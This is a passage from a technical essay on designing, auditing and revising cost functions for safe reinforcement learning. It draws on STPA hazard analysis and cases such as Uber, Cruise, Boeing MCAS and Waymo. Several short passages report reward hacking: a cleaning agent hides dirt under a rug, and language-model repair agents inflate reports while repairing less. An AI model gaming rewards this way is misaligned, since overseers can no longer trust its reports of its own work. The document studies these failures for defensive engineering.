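An analyst could have caught the mismatch while writing the requirement during a hazard analysis. "The robot shall not enter the zone" applies to every trip, so a formula that averages over trips does not express it.

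However, writing a better constraint is easier than satisfying it. Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of stricter constraint on the goal-driving task, including some that acted directly on the worst episodes. None of the 17 policies they plotted, including one with no constraint, brought the average of the worst tenth of episodes within the budget. As the penalties grew, the reward fell towards zero while that average stayed above about 130. Several methods succeeded on simulated running robots with a speed limit, where agents could often earn a high reward without breaking the rule. A team that corrects its constraint may therefore find that no available method can satisfy it while still doing the job.

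A cost that depends only on the current step is another poor proxy. It would miss a violation such as a vehicle's average speed over some period exceeding a limit, an example from *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026).

### A wrong threshold or assumption

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent from DeepMind and Google that ran the cooling plants of a university campus and a large commercial building. It alternated daily with the existing rule-based controller for three months at each site. The agent learned from recorded data to predict the plant's energy use and its future measurements. Every five minutes it considered up to 100,000 possible actions and discarded those that broke a limit or that it predicted would lead to a breach.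 It usually chose the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use, allowing for uncertainty. The agent used 9 per cent less energy than the existing controller at one site and 13 per cent less at the other.

Building managers and engineers from Trane Technologies, which supplied the control systems, helped to write the limits. There were 59 on the agent's actions and 24 on the plant's measurements. Although these people knew the plants well, some of the limits were wrong:

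- Some combinations of limits left the agent with no permitted action at all.
- Some limits forbade actions that the existing controller was taking.
- Some limits on measurements were so tight that the existing controller broke them too.

Luo and colleagues explain that a manager can easily say whether a particular situation breaks a rule, but finds it very hard to list every rule in advance. The managers had never needed to state their rules so exactly.

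All these mistakes made the limits too strict, so they were fairly easy to notice. The agent either produced no action or avoided something the existing controller did. A limit that was too loose would have caused neither symptom. The mistakes were also fairly harmless. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the agent handed control back to the existing controller when it had no safe action. Thomas's check for contexts where a command is hazardous whether given or withheld could have found some of the conflicts on paper, but it would not have shown that a temperature limit was a degree too tight.

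False assumptions can be much more dangerous. The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic function called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle. A false reading from one sensor was enough to trigger it, as happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

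Boeing had assessed this hazard during design, according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*. It considered unwanted activation of MCAS up to its full power and rated it "major", less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". For this rating, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement, counter it immediately with the normal controls, and follow a memorised procedure if it continued. These assumptions were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator.

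Boeing checked the rating with pilots in a flight simulator by moving the simulated tail surface as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause the movement. On the accident flights, the false reading also made the captain's control column shake, and warnings appeared that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. Pilots could respond as Boeing had assumed, but they did not do so immediately or reliably. Over six minutes of the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The Ethiopian crew apparently switched MCAS off, but the aircraft was already set nose-down, and MCAS acted again after the switches returned to normal. A different crew had landed the same Lion Air aircraft safely on its previous flight by switching MCAS off after several nose-down movements.

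### A measurement that the agent can influence

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) simulates a small room with four pieces of dirt, a bin and a cleaning robot. A simple sensor rewards the robot for every square that does not look dirty. The robot can carry dirt to the bin or cover it with a rug, and the sensor registers the square as clean either way. In its final test, an agent trained on this reward covered two pieces of dirt and put none in the bin.

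Osei then added a cost of 1 for covering dirt and for still carrying a piece when the episode ended. The retrained agent covered nothing and delivered two of the four pieces. Osei concludes that the cost eliminated the gaming, but the agent still incurred a cost of 1 in its final test because it picked up a piece of dirt and never delivered it. Demonstrations of honest cleaning, which made up half of each training batch, also helped. In an earlier version that gradually phased them out, the agent's performance fell back towards the original level.

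Shen reports similar behaviour from language-model agents that repair software and publish evidence that the repair works. When the reward depended on the published report, training pushed the score close to its maximum while the agents did less actual repair.

Both agents gamed a reward, but a cost has the same weakness if the agent can affect the sensor behind it. Suppose the warehouse robot's monitor relies on the scanner, and a tall load blocks part of the beam. The robot can then lower its measured cost by approaching people from the blocked side. STPA's control structure is a good place to look for this fault, because the analyst can check whether the controller's own actions could make any of its feedback wrong. Osei already knew the exploits when writing the cost, so the experiment doesn't show whether an analyst would have thought of the rug.

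### A safety rule that creates a hazard

The Uber car had a rule to prevent false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. When the software detected an emergency that required hard braking, it waited one second before braking. During that second, the software checked the danger and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. In Tempe, the second began 1.2 seconds before the impact. When it ended, the car could no longer avoid the collision, and its design did not allow hard braking just to reduce the injury. It hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

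By a rough calculation, braking at the system's limit of 7 m/s² throughout those 1.2 seconds would have reduced the impact speed to about 17 mph (28 km/h). The real reduction would have been smaller, because the system also limited how quickly braking could build up. Still, an analyst who applies the guideword "late" to the braking command will soon ask what a one-second delay would do at 45 mph, a speed at which the car travels 20 metres per second.

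In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph and stopped with her underneath. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened next from investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the taxi began to pull over and dragged the woman 6 metres. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The taxi stopped early only because it detected a slipping wheel, and might otherwise have dragged her up to 30 metres.

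Such a manoeuvre is meant to reach what engineers call a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that makes a further crash less likely. Leaving the traffic lane is often sensible, and Cruise had faced heavy criticism for stranded taxis that blocked streets. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles over the fault, saying that the taxi could pull over "instead of remaining stationary", according to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

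STPA involves asking when giving a command would be dangerous. Pulling over is clearly dangerous "when somebody is under the car or touching it". The resulting requirement would keep the car still after a collision until the software or a remote operator knows where everybody is, and Koopman recommends something similar. Remote staff connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, so even a short wait would have let a person decide. But a rule that the car must always stay still would also be wrong, because the car might have stopped on a railway crossing. Language models that refuse harmless requests have a milder form of the same fault.

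### Would a hazard analysis have found these faults?

STPA classifies dangerous commands as missing, given, mistimed or held for the wrong duration. These categories cover every dangerous command, so after an accident caused by one, analysts can always find a category that fits. A fairer test of STPA is whether they could have identified the danger from what they knew beforehand.

Uber's analysts could have anticipated that people would cross the road away from crossings. The company's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators had seen people do this and were trained for it. A fix also seems to have been possible. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. The unit that tested the cars had no formal safety plan. It knew about the hazard but relied on the operator to deal with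 it, and the NTSB found that the operator was looking at her phone.

The Cruise case is harder to judge. Analysts using STPA identify a dangerous context first and its causes later. A person can end up under a car after many kinds of collision, so an analyst could list that context without imagining the exact sequence of events in this crash. Few would have imagined it, and according to Koopman, staff described the scenario in terms such as "insane hypothetical". The commissioned reports did not cover Cruise's safety engineering, so they don't show whether an analyst had already listed this context.

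Boeing is the clearest example of a failure that hazard analysis did not prevent. The company did the analysis, identified the right hazard and tested it with pilots, but underestimated its severity. The severity rating determines how demanding the requirements for equipment, procedures and training will be, so the mistake affected everything that followed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for how several simultaneous alerts would affect the pilots.

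STPA might have done better, because analysts using it treat pilots as controllers and look for reasons they might fail to give a command that safety requires. Confusing feedback is one of the standard reasons. But an analyst who trusted the FAA's guidance could have considered it and dismissed it. A hazard analysis helps people use what they know more systematically, but it protects much less against a false belief they all share.

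The Boeing case suggests that analysts should test an assumed response together with the failure that makes it necessary. The faulty sensor caused the dangerous movement and also set off alarms that made a quick response less likely. Boeing's simulator tests included the movement but not the alarms, so the assumed response was tested under easier conditions than the real failure would create. Dust that blinds both the scanner and the camera undermines a fault tree in a similar way.

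A false assumption in a cost function is especially hard to detect because the training simulator may be built on the same assumption. Suppose the warehouse analysts assume that people step aside when the robot sounds its horn, so they assign no cost to approaching people slowly. If the simulated workers also step aside, the policy may learn to clear its path by driving at people with the horn on, and its measured cost will stay at zero. In the noisiest aisles of the real warehouse, people wear ear protection and don't hear the horn. An afternoon of testing the horn in those aisles would probably reveal the mistake, while a tighter budget or longer training would not.

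## How can a cost function be audited?

Testing the horn is one part of a longer audit, much of which can be done before anyone trains an agent. At that stage, fixing a fault means editing the code rather than training again. Once training has begun, the auditor can search for hazards that the agent reaches without incurring any cost, and later measure how often they occur.

### Tracing every hazard to a cost and back

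The auditor first needs the full specification, which includes the budget, the discount factor, the step length and the events that end an episode. Researchers often leave parts of it out. Of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues studied most closely, only one fully described its reward function, discount factor, ending conditions and step length.

The auditor then goes through the hazard table and looks for the cost, block or design change that deals with each hazard. Any hazard without one is an omission. For the warehouse robot, H-1 (too close to a person) has the three costs from the brake table and a cost for the hazard itself. H-2 (falling load) has a cap on deceleration and a separate cost.

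Tracing in the other direction starts from the code, where every cost term should lead back to a hazard. A term that does not is often a guess about good behaviour. Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 driving papers they reviewed included such guesses, for instance rewards for staying near the centre of the lane. A penalty for leaving the centre of the aisle discourages the robot from steering around somebody. The auditor should also look for two terms that count the same harm, such as a collision penalty and a repair-cost penalty that both include damage to the car. The overlap in H-1 is deliberate, so the record should explain it.

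### Guidewords for the cost signal

A cost is a message from the monitor to the learner, so an analyst can apply guidewords to it, as with any other message in SHARD.

| Guideword | Fault in the warehouse | Effect on the agent | Quick test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | The scanner's beam passes over a kneeling person | Incurs no cost for driving at kneeling people | Compare the cost with the simulator's true positions |
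| Late | The monitor processes each scan half a second late | Incurs the cost for keeping its speed after it has begun to brake | Compare the times of the event and the cost |
| Spurious | The monitor takes a trolley for a person | Becomes needlessly timid | Run the robot in an aisle without people |
| Wrong sign | The program adds the cost to the reward, as in the formula printed in the delivery vehicle study | Seeks out the hazard | Calculate the total for one crash |
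| Wrong size | The scanner reports millimetres and the program reads them as metres | Has no reason to prefer a shallow intrusion to a deep one | Compare intrusions of 1 and 40 centimetres |

The last fault is easy to miss because the program still assigns a cost whenever it should. The graded cost described earlier rises with the depth of an intrusion, up to a cap at 1 metre. If the program has a unit error, intrusions of 1 and 40 centimetres both reach the cap and receive a cost of 1.

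In *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) repeated an earlier study of a simulated self-driving car and found that one method of detecting collisions missed them. Depending on a setting in the code, the program either used the simulator's collision sensors or checked whether the distance between two objects had fallen to zero. In random tests on a left-turn route, the sensors recorded an average of 9.2 collisions per run with the vehicle ahead. The distance check recorded none on that route or the other two. In most collisions, the logged distance came close to zero without reaching it. A cost based on that check would have stayed at zero through all those crashes.

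### Ranking hand-made trajectories

People find it hard to put a number on a trajectory but can often tell which of two is better. Knox and colleagues therefore suggest writing a few trajectories by hand and checking that the totals put them in the order people would choose. Take the naive 1.4-metre rule from earlier and three trajectories:

- Stop: at full speed, the robot detects somebody 3 metres ahead, brakes immediately and stops 1.6 metres away.
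- Slow pass: the robot passes a worker in a side bay, half a metre from its path, at 0.5 m/s. At that speed it can stop within 0.16 metres.
- Crash: the robot brakes too late, as in the collision traced earlier.

During the slow pass, the robot is within 1.4 metres of the worker for

$$2\sqrt{1.4^2 - 0.5^2} \approx 2.6 \text{ metres},$$

which takes 5.2 seconds, or 52 steps.

| Trajectory | Naive distance cost | Cost from the hazard table |
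|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 0 |
| Slow pass | 52 | 0 |
| Crash | 7 | 10 |

The naive rule gives the careful pass seven times the cost of hitting somebody. It also encourages speeding, since passing the same worker at 2 m/s takes only 13 steps. The other cost has a gap too. It totals 0 for the faster pass because the worker stands beside the robot's path, even though a single step would put the worker in it.

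Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn this check into a score. If $P$ is the number of pairs that the function ranks as people do and $Q$ the number it ranks the other way, then without ties the score is

$$\frac{P - Q}{P + Q}.$$

People prefer both the stop and the slow pass to the crash. The naive rule ranks one of these two pairs correctly and the other incorrectly, so it scores 0, while the cost from the hazard table scores 1. In a study, 11 practitioners chose between ready-made rewards for the food-and-water grid, and with the score they picked one that trained a good agent 41 per cent more often. Collecting the judgements is manageable, as one expert compared 148 pairs of clips for the lunar lander study by Muslimani and colleagues, which used the same score.

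A perfect score covers only the pairs on the list. None of the three trajectories involves a tall load, so a cost function with no term for tipping could also score 1. The auditor needs at least one pair for every hazard in the table.

### Searching for hazards at zero cost

Hand-made trajectories contain only what the auditor thought of, and a search can find others. The auditor writes a separate hazard check, $h$, that uses the simulator's true positions, and looks for trajectories $\tau$ with

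$$h(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad C(\tau) = 0,$$

where $C$ is the total cost. One way to find them is to train a second agent that controls the people in the simulator. It earns a reward when the robot reaches a hazard and loses some of it for every cost the robot incurs.

Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, built most of such a search, but without a cost function to compare against. They tested a robot that delivers parts in a car factory and has laser scanners that trigger an emergency stop. The second agent was a simulated worker that chose a walking speed and a turning rate. It earned between 100 and 200 points for a collision, depending on the worker's and robot's speeds, and up to 1 point per step for being near the moving robot. Collisions did not count if the worker walked into a stationary robot or ran into a moving one from behind.

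The worker learned to exploit a gap between the areas that the scanners covered. It caused more collisions than random movement in 24 of 27 comparisons across different starting positions and scanner settings. But an earlier version, rewarded at every step, sometimes scored more easily by stepping in front of the robot, triggering the emergency stop, moving away so that the robot restarted, and repeating this until time ran out. Huck and colleagues fixed this by rewarding only the riskiest moment of each run. The auditor's reward therefore needs the same checks as the cost.

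A long list of collisions may also contain the same fault many times. Huck and colleagues sorted collisions into nine types, and the improved worker found more types than random movement in four of nine settings and fewer in one. Giamattei and colleagues re-examined a learned tester that had beaten random tests in the original study, and found that the two produced about the same number of violations when collisions were measured in the same way for both. A redesigned tester beat random tests, so learned search can work, but an auditor should run a random search alongside it.

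In *STPA-RL*, Chang, Kwon and Kwon (2024) use a learning agent to carry out the last step of an STPA on railway platform doors. (The similarly named RL-STPA does the reverse.) Four door positions, three train states, an obstacle or none, and the commands "open" and "close" make 48 combinations. The agent earns rewards for safe commands and penalties for unsafe ones, so it learns to avoid hazards rather than reach them. Chang and colleagues then simulate 1,000 episodes and save every path that still ends in one of their four hazards.

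The saved paths gave 38 loss scenarios. In one, the doors of a stopped train are opening, the train becomes ready to leave, and the controller commands "open" again. The most frequent hazard, at 38 per cent of the total, was failing to close the doors for departure. That figure describes an imperfectly trained agent, not real platform doors. A short program could list all 48 combinations and mark the hazardous half, so the search mainly adds the paths that lead to those combinations. An auditor can save paths from the warehouse robot in the same way and keep those that reach a hazard but are assigned zero cost.

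Failures from early in training can help testers find failures in the final agent. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, tested a simulated humanoid that fell about once in 110,000 episodes. They trained a network on the falls of earlier, weaker versions of the agent to predict which starting positions were dangerous, then tested the final agent from those positions. They needed a median of 33 episodes to find a fall, about 3,100 times fewer than with random testing. This works only if the final agent's failures are related to those of the earlier versions. For language models, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train one model to exploit a learned reward and a classifier to recognise the exploits.

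### Tests that do not depend on the cost

After training, a team that has not seen the cost function should measure the hazards with different equipment, which could be ceiling cameras if the cost relied on the robot's scanner. If the cameras record a person the monitor missed, that proves a measurement fault. Agreement between the two is weaker evidence, because both may use the same wrong stopping distance. The team should also write its own test cases, as the verification team in the delivery vehicle study did.

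Perturbation tests show how far conditions can change before the policy fails. The plan of Senczyszyn and colleagues includes blocking up to half of a sensor's view, delaying its readings by up to five frames and delaying the motors by up to five steps. For the warehouse robot, a delay of five steps adds a metre to the stopping distance at full speed, so a test would show whether the policy leaves that much room. A policy that tolerates each disturbance separately may still fail when two coincide, such as dust and a worn brake, but combinations are harder to cover. The plan lists eight kinds of disturbance. Five levels of each would make 390,625 combinations, and testing each combination 20 times would take nearly 8 million flights.

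Model checking can cover every path through a model of a system. Given a finite set of states and the possible moves between them, a program proves that no path reaches a forbidden state, or calculates the probability that one does. The technique suits small parts of the warehouse system, such as the four-state automaton for late braking or the cap on deceleration. A model of the whole warehouse is too large. With 10,000 positions for the robot, 20 speeds and 10,000 positions for one person, it has 2 billion states, and each further person multiplies that by 10,000. A neural network is also hard to check because nobody can read its rules. Analysts can build a simplified model from recorded runs, but the proof then applies only to that model, and only if they have written the right formula.

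### What clean runs can establish

Suppose that runs are independent and each fails with probability $p$. The chance of 20 clean runs is then $(1-p)^{20}$. The highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^{20} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.14 .$$

After 20 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent. After 100 such runs it could be up to 3 per cent, and after 1,000 up to 0.3 per cent. The upper limit is roughly $3/n$ for $n$ runs.

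Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, give the general formula for $k$ failures in $n$ runs. The limit is the value of $p$ at which

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j} p^j (1-p)^{n-j} = 0.05 .$$

Senczyszyn and colleagues report that the drone succeeded 95 per cent of the time in light wind. If that means one failure in 20 trials, the true failure rate could be as high as 22 per cent.

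For a robot that works continuously, the calculation uses hours. If intrusions occur at random at a rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To confirm the warehouse's limit of 0.001 an hour, the operator needs

$$e^{-0.001\,T} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = \frac{\ln 20}{0.001} \approx 3{,}000 \text{ hours}$$

without an intrusion. One intrusion raises the requirement to about 4,700 hours. Ten robots working 16 hours a day would complete 3,000 hours in 19 days, but confirming the underlying limit of one injury per million hours would take them 51 years.

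The robot's rate also has to be well below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. It has a 22 per cent chance of completing 3,000 clean hours at half the tolerable rate, and a 74 per cent chance at a tenth of it. The result applies only to the policy and conditions tested, so the count has to start again if the robot is retrained.

### Testing dangerous situations more often

Importance sampling reduces the burden by running more tests in dangerous situations and then correcting for their frequency. The estimated failure probability is

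$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i f_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\text{how often situation } i \text{ arises in reality}}{\text{how often it arises in the tests}},$$

where $f_i$ is 1 if test $i$ fails and 0 if not.

Suppose that in one encounter in 1,000 somebody steps out from behind a shelf just ahead, that the robot hits 4 per cent of these people, and that it never hits anybody else. The true probability is 0.00004 per encounter. A plain simulation would need a million encounters to produce 40 collisions. If the simulator instead makes people step out in half of 2,000 encounters, it produces 40 collisions among 1,000 such events, each with a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimate is

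$$\frac{40 \times 0.002}{2{,}000} = 0.00004,$$

which is correct and takes one five-hundredth of the work.

The savings are smaller when nobody knows in advance where the failures are. Uesato and colleagues used their network to choose the tests, aiming for an estimate within a factor of three of the truth with 95 per cent confidence. This took 750 runs instead of 11,000 for a simulated car, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid. According to *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), importance sampling first needs many examples of failure to learn from, which the search during training can supply.

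The method gives a misleading estimate when it misses a kind of failure. Suppose the robot also hits every kneeling person, and one encounter in 10,000 involves a kneeling person. The true probability of a collision is then 0.00014. There is a 90 per cent chance that none of the 1,000 ordinary encounters in the test includes a kneeling person, in which case the estimate is still 0.00004. That estimate looks precise because it is based on 40 collisions, but the true probability is 3.5 times as high.

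Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove that such an error can be very large while the usual measure of uncertainty looks acceptable. In their example, a bell-shaped random disturbance causes failure when it is very high or very low, but the tests concentrate on high values. If the disturbance is standard normal and failures occur above 4 and below −3, tests centred on 4 almost never go below −3, so they estimate the probability of failure at about 0.00003 when it is really 0.0014. Wrong frequencies in the simulator also cause errors. If people step out ten times as often as its designer assumed, the estimate for that danger is ten times too low.

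Dietrich and colleagues guard against overlooked failures by always drawing a fixed share of tests from ordinary conditions. If that share is half, no weight can exceed 2, and they can calculate an upper limit on the failure probability that allows for failures the tests did not include. For 2,000 tests at 95 per cent confidence, the allowance is

$$\frac{7 \ln 40}{3 \times 1{,}999} \times 2 \approx 0.0086,$$

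more than 200 times the estimate in the warehouse example. Most of the saving disappears once the auditor wants a guarantee about unknown failures. Importance sampling makes known dangers cheap to measure, but only a large number of ordinary tests can limit the others.

### Hazards that nobody listed

No audit can show that the list of hazards is complete. If nobody thought of a battery fire, every listed hazard would still have a cost, the second agent would earn nothing for starting a fire, and 3,000 hours without an intrusion could include several smoking batteries. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not guaranteed to find every loss scenario. Observers can catch some omissions during the test hours by recording anything that surprises or harms somebody, whether or not it is on the list.

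Two independent lists also allow a rough estimate of what both missed, by a method that biologists use to count fish. In the comparison on a car's collision-avoidance system, the FMEA analyst's 21 hazards included 13 of the 22 on the STPA list, going by the paper's diagram. If that analyst found the same share of all hazards, the total is

$$21 \times \frac{22}{13} \approx 36,$$

about six more than the 30 that the two found between them. The true number is probably higher, because a hazard that is obvious to one analyst tends to be obvious to the other, which inflates the overlap. The calculation also cannot count a hazard that neither analyst would ever have thought of.

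## When and how should a cost function be revised?

Some of the hazards that an audit misses appear only once the robot is at work. Conditions also change after the analysis, for example when the operator rearranges the shelves. Revising a cost function takes six steps:

1. Something in operation contradicts the analysis, and the operator restricts the robot until the cause is clear.
2. Analysts update the hazard log, the maintained record of hazards, causes and controls.
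3. They correct the safety requirement that turned out to be wrong or incomplete.
4. A programmer changes the cost, and the simulator if it relied on the same mistake.
5. The team retrains the policy.
6. Testers repeat every earlier test, including those that seem unrelated to the change.

Senczyszyn and colleagues describe a similar loop for their drone. The loop ends when the agent meets its safety criteria and is ready for deployment, but much of the evidence that a cost function is wrong appears after that point.

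### Warning signs before an accident

Bragg and Habli distinguish lagging indicators, which measure harm that has already happened, from leading indicators, which show that a system is moving towards a hazard. When harm is rare, lagging indicators give almost no warning. Suppose that in the warehouse robot's first 1,000 hours, ceiling cameras record 30 intrusions, when the tolerable number was one. At one injury per thousand intrusions, the chance that nobody has been hurt yet is

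$$e^{-30/1000} \approx 0.97 .$$

An operator who counts only injuries will probably see a perfect record, although the robot is 30 times over its limit.

Under UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, lagging indicators alone are not enough. In *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain that the standard ties measurements with thresholds to specific safety claims. Crossing a threshold shows that the claim is false, but staying within it does not show that it is true. They therefore propose monitoring the indicators too. If a loss occurs before any leading indicator has crossed its threshold, the set of indicators has a gap.

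Broken assumptions can give a warning even before near misses do. Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, recommends deriving indicators from the assumptions behind a particular system, because decades of work on general indicators, such as maintenance backlogs, have made little progress. The warehouse simulator, for example, assumes that somebody steps out from behind a shelf in one encounter in 1,000, and the cameras can be used to check that rate.

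In a constrained learner, the multiplier is another leading indicator. If the operator retrains the policy every few months on recent conditions and the final multiplier keeps rising, staying within the budget requires giving up more and more reward. Perhaps somebody has moved the fastest-selling goods to the busiest aisle. The policy still meets its budget, but the pressure to loosen that budget will grow.

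These indicators are most useful when they are linked to the reasoning they could overturn. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposes keeping this argument up to date during operation. In the warehouse, the figure of one in 1,000 supports the simulator's design, the estimated collision rate and the choice of tests. If the figure is wrong, an analyst can follow the links to everything that depends on it. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* calls this spread of consequences a "ripple effect", and notes that standards require revision but offer little advice on how to do it. Practical applications of dynamic safety cases "remain scarce", according to *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and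 colleagues, 2025), which applies the idea to robots that work alongside people.

### Revising the cost for blind corners

The robot encountered people 20,000 times in its first 1,000 hours. The designers expected people to step out from behind shelves in 20 of those encounters, but the cameras recorded 200. Of the 30 intrusions, 27 happened when someone stepped out like this. In the closest cases, the scanner first detected the person 0.6 metres ahead. When the robot is closer than that to the end of a shelf, the scanner has a view around it.

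Tightening the distance cost, so that at full speed it applies within 2.8 metres of a person instead of 1.4, would mostly change the robot's behaviour in the wrong encounters. In 99 out of 100, nobody steps out from behind a shelf, and the robot can avoid the larger cost by stopping further away. If a quarter of its 20 encounters an hour are with somebody working at a shelf, and it waits a minute each time, it loses five minutes an hour and blocks the aisle for everyone behind it. When a person does step out 0.6 metres ahead of a robot at full speed, they are already inside both distances, so braking comes too late to avoid the cost. The robot has to slow down beforehand, but the learner gets evidence of this in only one encounter in a hundred.

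The analysts therefore add a scenario to the log under H-1 (too close to a person) and write a new requirement: the robot shall approach a blind corner slowly enough to stop for anyone who steps out. The highest speed that meets it follows from the stopping distance:

$$\frac{v^2}{2 \times 2} + 0.2\,v = 0.6 \quad\Rightarrow\quad v = 1.2 \text{ m/s}.$$

The new cost is

$$c = \begin{cases} \max(0,\; v - 1.2) & \text{within 1.4 metres of a blind corner ahead} \\ 0 & \text{elsewhere.} \end{cases}$$

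From further away, the robot can stop in time even at full speed. With a tall load, which limits braking to 1 m/s², the speed limit drops to about 0.9 m/s. A cautious designer would set both limits a little lower to leave a margin.

The original cost for H-1 stays, and the simulator now makes people step out in one encounter in 100. The robot might eventually learn to slow down at corners from that correction alone, but it learns much faster with the new cost. It passes 30 blind corners an hour and meets somebody stepping out once every five hours, so the new cost gives it 150 times as many occasions to learn from. If slowing down adds two seconds per corner, the robot delivers 59 bins an hour instead of 60.

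The revision adds the assumptions that nobody first appears closer than 0.6 metres and that the robot's map shows every blind corner. The second assumption fails if a pallet left in an aisle creates a corner that is not on the map. Both assumptions go into the hazard log and can be checked with the cameras.

### A retrained policy is a new policy

The same neural network controls the robot at corners and everywhere else, so training it to slow down at corners can also change how it passes people in open aisles. A shared budget makes such side effects more likely. Suppose the budget for H-1 is 10, and the old policy has a cost of 6 at corners and 4 elsewhere. If retraining cuts the cost at corners to 1, the cost elsewhere can rise to 9 without exceeding the budget. Near misses in open aisles could then more than double. Setting a separate budget for corners and limiting the cost elsewhere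 to 4 would prevent this.

Bragg and Habli's safety argument for reinforcement learning includes a separate claim of "safe reconfiguration", which requires that a change in behaviour not introduce a new hazard. The evidence for it includes all the earlier tests and another 3,000 clean hours. Ten robots need 19 days to complete those hours, so a team that retrains its policy every two weeks will never finish. It is better to combine small changes into one revision and handle urgent hazards with temporary speed limits.

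Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, documented a side effect of this kind in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had features to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, a software release changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car stopping for a school bus with flashing red lights sometimes determined that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on. The older features caused the trouble only in combination with the new predictions, so tests of the predictions alone could easily have missed it. Waymo does not say in the filing whether any of this software learned from a cost.

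Waymo reported no collisions from this behaviour and changed the software so that staying stopped for a school bus takes priority over getting out of the way. This may not have been enough. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the regulator NHTSA is reviewing the fix, and that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said the update was complete.

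Measures against one hazard can also make another worse. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) states that cars could drive at speed into freeway construction zones. It lists two causes, failing to recognise the zone and "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards".

### Treating the written cost as evidence

Revision begins only after somebody notices a problem. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) presents a method meant to make an agent cautious before then. The method treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the environments they had in mind. In other environments, the agent considers every reward that would have led to equally good behaviour in training.

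The method describes behaviour by features, such as the distance driven on grass, and gives each feature a weight. Let $\tilde{w}$ be the weights the designer wrote and $w$ a candidate for the weights the designer really wanted. The probability of the candidate is

$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde{\phi})}{Z(w)}\; P(w).$$

Here $\tilde{\phi}$ holds the average feature totals of an agent that follows $\tilde{w}$ in the training environment, and $\beta$ is the designer's assumed skill at writing rewards. $P(w)$ is the candidate's probability before anyone sees the written reward. $Z(w)$ corrects for candidates that would score almost any behaviour highly.

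The same reasoning works for costs. Take the loading dock with a one-metre drop, and suppose the training warehouse had no dock. The feature "over the edge" is then zero for every possible training run, so its weight changes neither $w \cdot \tilde{\phi}$ nor $Z(w)$. The written cost gives no information about that weight, even if the designer set it to zero. The agent samples several candidates and chooses the trajectory $\xi$ that does best under the worst of them:

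$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\; \min_{w}\; w \cdot \phi(\xi).$$

If the sampled costs for going over the edge are 0, 10 and 1,000, the robot plans as if the cost were 1,000 and takes another route.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design on small grid maps. The designer's reward covered dirt, grass and a target, but the test maps also contained lava. An agent that took the reward literally often drove into the lava. Agents using inverse reward design mostly avoided it, even when they had no lava detector and received only 50 raw measurements for each square. Results were worse when the reward depended on a classifier trained only on the three safe terrains, because the classifier could label lava as the target. A warehouse monitor that classifies everything it detects as "person", "trolley" or "empty" has the same weakness.

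The method assumes that the designer's reward works well in training, that the features can express what matters, and that the designer's mistakes follow a simple random pattern. The last assumption fails if the designer always overlooks the same kind of danger. If the feature list includes nothing about speed near corners, the method cannot make the robot cautious there. Worst-case planning also avoids harmless novelties, so the robot might refuse to enter a newly built aisle. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key to solving this. In the warehouse, strong disagreement among the candidate costs could trigger a review.

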